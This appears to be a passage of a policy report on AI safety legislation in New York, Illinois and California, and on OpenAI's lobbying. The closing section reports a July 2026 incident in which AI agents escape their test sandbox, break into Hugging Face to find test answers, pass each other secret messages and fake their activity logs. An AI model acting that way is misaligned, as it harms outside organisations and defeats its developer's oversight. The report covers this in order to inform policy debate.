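In the second week of December, Hochul sent the bill back with its entire text replaced by SB 53's language, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The table compares the bill that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the 2026 amendment.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
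|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | A written safety protocol in operation, a redacted copy online, and safeguards against unreasonable risk | A published framework, and a transparency report no later than release |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No deployment | No ban |
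| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or events such as theft of model weights that show an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already done harm; also deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Federal reporting standard as a substitute | None | Allowed if the state designates one; New York gets copies |
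| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Other enforcement | Court orders at the attorney general's request | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The largest change removed any rule about how safe a model must be. Under the June bill, a company's protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked, and the company had to put safeguards in place before deployment. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, a company can have a weak framework and still comply, as long as it follows what it has published.

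The June bill also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for uses such as training and evaluation, so the ban would have applied to a dangerous model that a company was using internally to run its business. In the amended law, deployment means making a model available to someone else.

Both versions give companies 72 hours to report an incident, but the amended law narrows what counts as one. Suppose that thieves copy the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, and nobody has been hurt. The June bill would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law copies SB 53's narrower definition, so the theft alone would not count. San Francisco Public Press reported that Gounardes had written the original clause to avoid this gap in California's law, but accepted the gap in the December negotiations.

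Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Her complaint was partly reasonable, because much of the June bill depended on the words "reasonable" and "appropriate", which developers would have had to interpret before any court did. The amended law replaces them with a list of subjects and fixed documents. But she could have added the list and kept the ban, and she did not explain in her message why greater precision required cutting fines by 90%.

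The amended law is stronger than the June bill in some ways. It adds regular summaries of risks from internal use, and it requires transparency reports and incident reports from every frontier developer, while the June bill imposed no duties on developers below its spending threshold. It also lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. MultiState noted that the final law lacks outside audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators had dropped both before the June vote, so the governor did not remove them.

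One of the provisions removed from the June bill, a clause on distillation, was less useful than its defenders suggested. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and the clause counted a model made this way as a frontier model if its computing cost was above $5 million. A source told Lapowsky that removing the clause "let China off the hook", since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly used distillation. But the bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a developer that had only distilled a few cheap models would have been exempt anyway.

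In negotiations after Hochul's draft, the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report suspected incidents, and secured the new state office. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they also changed the wording so that a company must explain how it "handles" risks instead of how it "approaches" them. Bores said the result had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

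### Lehane's welcome

OpenAI's first known public statement on the RAISE Act came when Hochul signed it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Lehane told the New York Times a single federal standard was still the best approach, but that "the combination of the Empire State with the Golden State" was "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support, and both companies said that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall.

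Lehane's remark makes sense only as praise for the planned replacement, because the June bill, which Hochul formally signed that day, did not match California's law. He did not mention the provisions that remained stricter in New York's version.

OpenAI gave up little by welcoming the RAISE Act, because it already had most of the same duties in California. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first draft and vetoing the bill. That draft's main effect would have been to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. The final version added more, including the shorter deadline and the new office. But it was still far from the patchwork of conflicting rules that OpenAI had warned about in 2024, and that warning had become a weaker argument against state laws.

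### Did OpenAI weaken the law through Hochul?

Calvin told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI had "successfully watered down" the law, in the magazine's paraphrase, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. He is mostly right that the rewrite weakened the bill, but the public evidence that OpenAI was responsible is weaker.

Some of the evidence does point toward OpenAI, including Politico's account of its lobbying and Lehane's claim of success with both governors. Hochul's spokespeople did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported in December that AI companies and startups had been asking for a law closer to SB 53, the outcome OpenAI praised a few days later. Axios did not name the companies, though, and OpenAI was one of several that would have benefited.

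Gounardes, who negotiated the amendment, described the pressure differently. He told San Francisco Public Press that it came from venture capitalists ("the VC community") and named Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups. He had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, since he had already used its chief executive's words against the industry. But he would have known mainly about lobbying aimed at legislators and the public, and not necessarily what OpenAI's lobbyists told the governor's staff, whom Calvin says the company pressured. Gounardes did confirm that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

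Hochul had other reasons to prefer California's text. President Trump signed his executive order against burdensome state AI laws on December 11, the same week her draft became public, and a law that matched one already in force was a little easier to defend. She was also running for re-election. San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that she had raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of the trade group Tech:NYC. Bores had also co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her while his bill was awaiting her decision. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

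Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, a local industry group, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Governor Hochul's draft ignored this. So she was not simply adopting lobbyists' requests. OpenAI quite likely asked her for a law like California's, since it wanted matching rules and Lehane says he worked through governors. The public record doesn't show whether she would have done the same without OpenAI.

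### Leading the Future

Hochul's rewrite coincided with an advertising campaign by Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with about $100 million, to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it regarded as holding the industry back. Brockman and his wife Anna have given $25 million. So has each of Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

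Bores became the fund's best-known target after he announced in October that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. In the week that Hochul returned his bill, more than six months before the election, the fund began running an advertisement saying that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs" and "fail to keep people safe". Lapowsky reported that one person who had seen the governor's changes guessed that "the super PAC scared her", calling this a "gut reaction". Hochul could hardly have drafted a complete replacement in response to an advertisement from the same week. However, the fund had announced its plans against Bores in November, so she had known for some time how it might respond to a politician who sponsored such a bill.

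Within days, Lehane was praising New York's law while a fund that OpenAI's president had helped finance was attacking the law's author. OpenAI addressed the connection on June 1, 2026, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. It said that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations". OpenAI added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

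OpenAI published the post after some of its employees had pressed Lehane about the fund at a tense meeting in May, an employee told Transformer. Several employees welcomed it, but it didn't mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the fund. A company spokesperson confirmed that he was consulted at the time and said he had no current involvement. Lehane told another outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

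Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the fund. He wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI also denied funding them, and said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI.

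Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name as shorthand for Brockman. That would reconcile Leamer's messages with the denials about money, but not with the statement that Brockman's gift had nothing to do with the company. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so a corporate gift from OpenAI to Leading the Future would appear in federal records. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, which makes the denials harder to check for that group.

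OpenAI's claim to have no "visibility" is the least convincing part of the post. One of the fund's largest donors runs the company with Altman, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped set up the fund. OpenAI can truthfully say that neither man reports to it on the fund's work, but most outsiders would not separate the men from the company so neatly. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, quoted Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, as saying that congressional offices routinely describe the fund's wishes as what "OpenAI wants". The newsletter concludes that OpenAI's leaders use the fund to kill regulation while keeping their distance from the fund. That goes further than the evidence, because Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave more than the Brockmans, and the fund's early opposition to state laws matched the founders' views at least as well as OpenAI's.

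By mid-2026 the fund had endorsed the amended version of the RAISE Act, the law it had attacked Bores for writing. Transformer saw this as a shift parallel to OpenAI's own. The spending against Bores still went ahead.

### The primary

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favor AI regulation, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million supporting him. The headline treats the fund as OpenAI's proxy, a description the company had rejected in its June 1 post. On June 23, 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who got 39% of the vote.

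The result does not show that the money worked, because Lasher was the favorite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, and told the companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the RAISE Act, gave Rogelberg a different explanation, that such spending partly serves to warn other politicians that they will become targets if they regulate AI without the industry's input. Bores saw it similarly. In his concession speech he said that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", NOTUS reported in *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. If that was the purpose, the fund may have partly succeeded even though the winner agrees with Bores, but its spending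 also gave other candidates a reason to expect $19 million from the opposite side.

### The next New York law

The rewritten law will soon bind OpenAI, which has until January 1, 2027 to register through a portal that New York opened in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, when Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A shutdown capability was one of the main requirements in SB 1047.

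A proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would go further by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, giving regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limiting the computing power they use, according to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it supports the proposal. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September the company hired Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, to oversee policy across the Northeast.

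## What is reverse federalism, and why did OpenAI begin to back state laws?

Reverse federalism is OpenAI's name for a plan to get a national AI safety law by starting in the states. A few large states pass matching laws, those laws become the standard that companies follow in practice, and Congress then adopts it. OpenAI turned to this plan after attempts to have the federal government block state laws failed. Lehane told Politico in May 2026 that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of regulation.

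### How the plan works

The plan needs only what Lehane called a "critical mass" of states. OpenAI does business everywhere, so once several large states require the same safety documents, it has little reason to behave differently in the others. Lehane wrote in his July 15 post that states could create a "de facto national standard" this way. Congress would find it easier to pass a law that large states had already tried.

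He asked states to adopt the same three elements: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious safety incidents, and independent audits. He credited California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding the audits. He accepted that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warned that without "discipline" the result would be "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws.

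Lehane's three elements do not include whistleblower protection, although the same post lists it among the duties OpenAI wants in federal law. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but a state that copied only those three elements would not.

Lehane also wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct "highly technical reviews", which he would leave to federal experts with access to classified systems. In 2024 Kwon had used national security to oppose a state law altogether. Lehane's 2026 argument is narrower, because the state laws OpenAI now supports also deal with chemical and biological weapons. Under those laws, state officials read companies' reports on these risks but do not test or approve models. Audits fit within Lehane's limits because private firms would conduct them. The wider regulatory powers in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0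 would probably exceed those limits.

Lehane had described an earlier version that February in a Fox News article, *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026). He called for "one rulebook with two clear roles," with Washington setting the standard for the most powerful systems and states dealing with matters such as schools, workplaces and consumer protection. He argued that states acting alone are often forced into a "liability-only approach" that punishes companies after harm occurs. California's law was already a counterexample, since it requires companies to publish their safety plans before anything goes wrong.

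According to Politico, Lehane explicitly modeled the plan on the technology industry's campaign on data privacy. Industry lobbyists had pushed for near-identical privacy laws in statehouses across the country while Congress debated a federal law. Privacy advocates widely regarded the state laws as giveaways, mainly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane replied that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to win back a public that was turning against AI. The precedent is also awkward for him because reverse federalism is meant to end in a federal law, and Congress never passed one on privacy.

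### What failed in Washington

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the year's budget bill. The vote suggested that Congress would not displace state laws without replacing them. Less than six weeks later, Lehane sent Governor Newsom his request for deemed compliance.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried another route, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a court challenge can take years. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework for Congress. According to Lawfare, the framework dropped the order's explicit threats to states' funding and kept a role for states in areas such as fraud and child safety, but it changed the wording more than the substance. Neither document stopped Illinois, where lawmakers gave the lack of federal action as their reason for going ahead (Schweikert, 2026,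 *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft joined a growing number of rival proposals in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. In September, Lehane was still urging Congress to act before it adjourned.

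These failures explain why OpenAI needed a plan for the states, but not why it supported the laws it did. In Illinois, it backed two very different bills within a few weeks.

### The liability bill in Illinois

Democratic State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

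The Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill used this term for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 people or more, or did property damage of $1 billion or more, through a weapon of mass destruction or serious misconduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

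Suppose a company tested a model carelessly, released it, and the model helped someone make a pathogen that killed 200 people. Without SB 3444, the victims' families could try to sue for negligence. Under the bill, if the company had published its two documents, the families would have had to show that it acted recklessly, which usually means it knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) that this standard is uncommon for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, whose liability typically does not depend on their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the shield covered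 only catastrophes and did not protect reckless companies.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that SB 3444 reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a case for limiting liability in an industry where one accident could bankrupt a company. US law limits liability for nuclear accidents, but it also requires reactor operators to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund to compensate victims. SB 3444 had no such fund.

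The safety conditions were also weak. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently have abandoned the protocol after release and kept the shield. The bill did not require incident reports, protect whistleblowers or set fines, so a developer that ignored it would have lost only the shield.

SB 3444 also revived the deemed compliance that Lehane had asked California for in his August 2025 letter. A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would have counted as meeting the bill's conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements or made an agreement with a federal agency. The bill's wording was tighter than Lehane's. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models and let the government release information about its evaluations of public models, and the developer had to certify to the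 attorney general that the agreement qualified. But the bill offered companies a larger benefit, since it would have protected them from lawsuits over mass deaths, while Lehane's proposal would have excused them from California's paperwork and inspections.

Another clause would have let developers comply by following a substantially similar law in another state. OpenAI has had to follow SB 53 since January, so it could probably have gained immunity in Illinois by doing what California already required. The act would also have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

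### The switch to SB 315

OpenAI stopped supporting Illinois's SB 3444 in May and endorsed Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said state laws were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach" (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

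The Illinois law follows California and New York on frameworks and incident reports, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. They report their findings to the state, and the public sees a high-level summary.

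This surprised Calvin, the company's critic at Encode, who told Politico he would have expected it to push for a copy of those laws "without audits". OpenAI's stated goal was for the state laws to match, and California had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 the previous summer. An Illinois law without audits would have matched the other two better and cost OpenAI less. Calvin thought the company's earlier moves had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", and that Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset", perhaps because the company had realized some of its approach was not working.

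Other industry groups raised the objection Calvin had expected from OpenAI. Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, told lawmakers that the audits violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework". He also called them an expensive burden on startups. That complaint was weak because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need audits, although Kudon argued that such revenue would soon be ordinary for an AI company. The trade group TechNet made a better objection, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because there were no national standards for AI safety audits.

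The audits are a real but limited concession by OpenAI. They check whether companies meet "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a vague framework could pass. But an auditor would be much more likely than a state office to discover that a company had quietly stopped following its framework.

Legislators also made concessions. Edly-Allen first sponsored a bill, supported by Anthropic, that added child-protection duties for chatbots and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. She moved to SB 315 after negotiators identified "recommendations and red lines". OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the talks, but Moore does not say whose red lines they were. Later amendments made clear that SB 315 created no civil liability. These amendments drew on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the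 state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI.

That change left existing law in place, whereas SB 3444 would have cut it back. OpenAI therefore gave up its shield and accepted yearly audits. It may have lost little by abandoning SB 3444, which Munis's experts had already said in April was unlikely to pass. That doesn't explain its endorsement of audits as well, because SB 315 had other supporters and OpenAI could have asked for a version without audits. O'Leary later praised the audits in particular in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, where she called the law "reverse federalism in action".

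### What the federal blueprint says about preemption

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI set out the federal half of the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI asks Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws as "the foundation for federal frontier safety legislation—not its endpoint". Once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place, it wants Congress to preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their role in areas such as youth protection, energy and education.

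The blueprint would add to what the states require. Developers would have to secure the weights of unreleased models, and the government would eventually test the most capable models before their release. Companies would also have to report unauthorized access to sensitive weights, a wider duty than SB 53's. But the blueprint is narrower in referring to incidents "involving deployed models", which may leave out models that a company uses only internally.

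The blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms, which contradicts OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in Illinois that spring. The bill's shield against negligence claims for mass deaths comes close to a blanket safe harbor, although OpenAI could answer that it was not one because it did not cover reckless conduct.

The table shows how much more OpenAI was willing to accept over ten months, and what it wanted in return.

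| | August 2025 letter | SB 3444 | SB 315 | Federal blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must do | Sign the EU Code or a federal agreement | Nothing, but it needs a published protocol and report to get the shield | Publish a framework, report incidents, hire a yearly auditor | Much the same as SB 315, plus weight security and, later, federal tests |
| What it gets in return | Relief from state requirements | Protection from most claims over catastrophes | Nothing | No state laws on the same risks |
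| Consequence of breaking the rules | None stated | Loss of the shield | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | "Enforceable consequences", not specified |

Under the testing rule, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed.

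Both points come from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique of the blueprint. Its main concern is that preemption could remove state laws before the federal rules work. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but it would take years to develop the tests, train the auditors and agree on the definitions that the federal system needs.

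OpenAI's wording offers some protection against this, since preemption would follow only when the federal framework was "in place", though that could mean the day Congress passes the law. The blueprint says that mandatory tests should wait until CAISI has enough expertise, but it sets no such condition for preemption. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could do the work.

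### A floor or a cap?

The strategy would give OpenAI much of what it asked of California in August 2025, because in both cases the state's attorney general would lose the power to enforce state rules on frontier safety. But the obligations would be much heavier, because a company would have to obey a federal law with audits and penalties, whereas the 2025 proposal would have let it avoid the state rules by signing an agreement. In the meantime, OpenAI has to comply with the state laws as they take effect, and it has less to gain from waiting than it would have had under SB 3444.

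On a generous reading, OpenAI wants a common minimum that can rise. The best evidence is its support for audits in Illinois, even though it was asking for state rules to match and audits made Illinois's different. It also backed audits in a Massachusetts bill, and by September it was endorsing stricter rules in California. Lehane wrote that month that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", and that until Congress acted states should "raise the bar". He had no reason to write that if OpenAI only wanted to hold the states to SB 53.

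On a skeptical reading, OpenAI is helping to write moderate rules now to block stricter ones later. Politico described the laws that Lehane favored as exposing OpenAI to "relatively few regulatory teeth". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed SB 315 but asked whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or let "relatively modest" standards become the long-term norm. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily for a federal framework that would override state laws. OpenAI says those groups do not speak for it, but it also asked for preemption in its own blueprint and in its March 2025 submission to the White House.

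The strongest evidence for the skeptics is the blueprint's preemption sentence, in which OpenAI asked Congress to displace every state law on the same risks, including stricter ones. If OpenAI had wanted only a common minimum, it could have asked for a federal standard that states may exceed, as they can with the minimum wage.

OpenAI's argument for reverse federalism is that states were able to act when Congress was not. If a single federal rule replaced state laws, and Congress made that rule too weak or failed to update it, states could no longer fill the gap as OpenAI now praises them for doing. There are still good reasons to want a single rule, including the worry that California would otherwise set policy for the whole country.

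The states have lost nothing so far, and OpenAI's conduct toward them since May looks more like support for minimum standards that get stricter over time. That could change quickly if Congress acts. A three-year freeze passed at the end of 2026 would last until the end of 2029. If it covered the frontier safety laws, it would suspend New York's just as it was due to take effect, along with the first two years of Illinois's audits, though federal audits would replace those. In July, Lehane wrote that many provisions of the Obernolte and Trahan draft were "thoughtful and worthy of support", but he did not say whether the freeze was one of them.

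## Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter SB 53, and has it kept to the law?

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, 2026, a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into another company. By then a state official had said that the law did not require a report of the break-in. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February. OpenAI denied this, and no regulator or court has publicly decided whether it broke the law.

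### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two advanced models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software linking their isolated test environment to the internet, and got out. They inferred that the test answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computers and entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

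About 1,200 agents found a message board and left each other secret messages there, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cited by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

### Was the break-in reportable?

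Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The table compares the California Legislature's definition of each kind with what happened in July.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Access to datasets; no reported injuries | No |
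| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Nothing near the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injuries | No |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

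The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. A model can escape, break into a company and stay there for days without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody gets hurt and the damage stays below the law's threshold. Lawmakers narrowed the bill in this direction before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) does not specify which kinds of incident they changed, so it is unclear whether the earlier text would have covered this attack.

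The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, and it is the only kind OpenAI might have had to report. The law exempts only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, though Mission Local wrote that it exempts all evaluations. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to falsify their logs.

The harder condition to judge is whether the attack "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July attack involved both. A developer could reasonably argue either way, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgment.

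At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR's study, which described the faked logs, came out later that month, so Snow may not have known about them. The hearing's background paper also left out the deception category, describing the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. But the Office kept to its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident differed from an ordinary one because a developer lost control of its own models.

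After the disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta also disclosed a breakout. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. New York's amended law will probably have the same gap.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's global affairs team made the request in a LinkedIn post. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which drew on a Politico report.

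OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents narrowly, as cases in which a model could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

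In his September 9 post, Lehane added a third element, which he said OpenAI had already advocated in California. A company would have to promptly notify an organization in writing if, during development or evaluation, its model got past the organization's security without authorization and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This wording is better than the August definition, which might not have covered a model that shut down a hospital's computers without touching confidential data.

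Of the changes OpenAI requested, the monitoring requirement best fits what went wrong in July. OpenAI did not notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company, and a law requiring it to monitor them might have led it to stop the attack sooner. Requiring OpenAI to notify the victim would not have helped Hugging Face, which found the intrusion first. Notice would help more when victims do not know they have been attacked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

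None of the three elements would have required OpenAI to tell the state about the July break-in. Deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the law's third kind of incident would have been the simplest way to make it reportable. Neither Lehane's post nor The Next Web's account of the August request mentions such a change. Lehane supported mandatory reports of "other serious AI incidents", but he wanted them under federal law and said OpenAI was still working out which incidents they should cover.

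The request still went well beyond reporting. A large developer's framework must already describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but the developer decides how to manage that risk. A monitoring duty would set rules for how companies run part of their research. In that respect, it is closer to SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, than to SB 53.

Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and he thought it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI. He found the company's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time.

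### The four other bills

Lehane's September post also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
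- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards.

The first two bills would help restore some of what SB 53 lost when lawmakers removed its audit requirement. But as Lehane described them, they cover who may act as an assessor or auditor and wouldn't require frontier developers to hire one. He repeated that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, and said California could help establish the rules in the meantime. The fourth bill would mostly impose costs on biotechnology companies.

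Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some of these bills to "the recent jump in capabilities", but did not say which bills he meant or whether the company had lobbied against them. The legislature had finalized the bills by September 9, so the endorsements could only influence whether Newsom signed them.

### How lawmakers responded

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31. Neither Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Senator Scott Wiener replied to Politico's questions about it, and no lawmaker appears to have introduced the amendment before the deadline. With its experience in Sacramento, OpenAI would have known how little could pass in that time. It may still have wanted to influence the next session, but it risked little by asking so late.

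On September 3, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", under which outsiders would verify that the companies were slowing the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The lawmakers wanted the companies to act at once while governments caught up, but the pact would not replace government action, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

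Wiener also said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, because it would have given the state several ways to act. An outside audit under that bill might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, though the auditors would have been checking compliance with a protocol OpenAI had written. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

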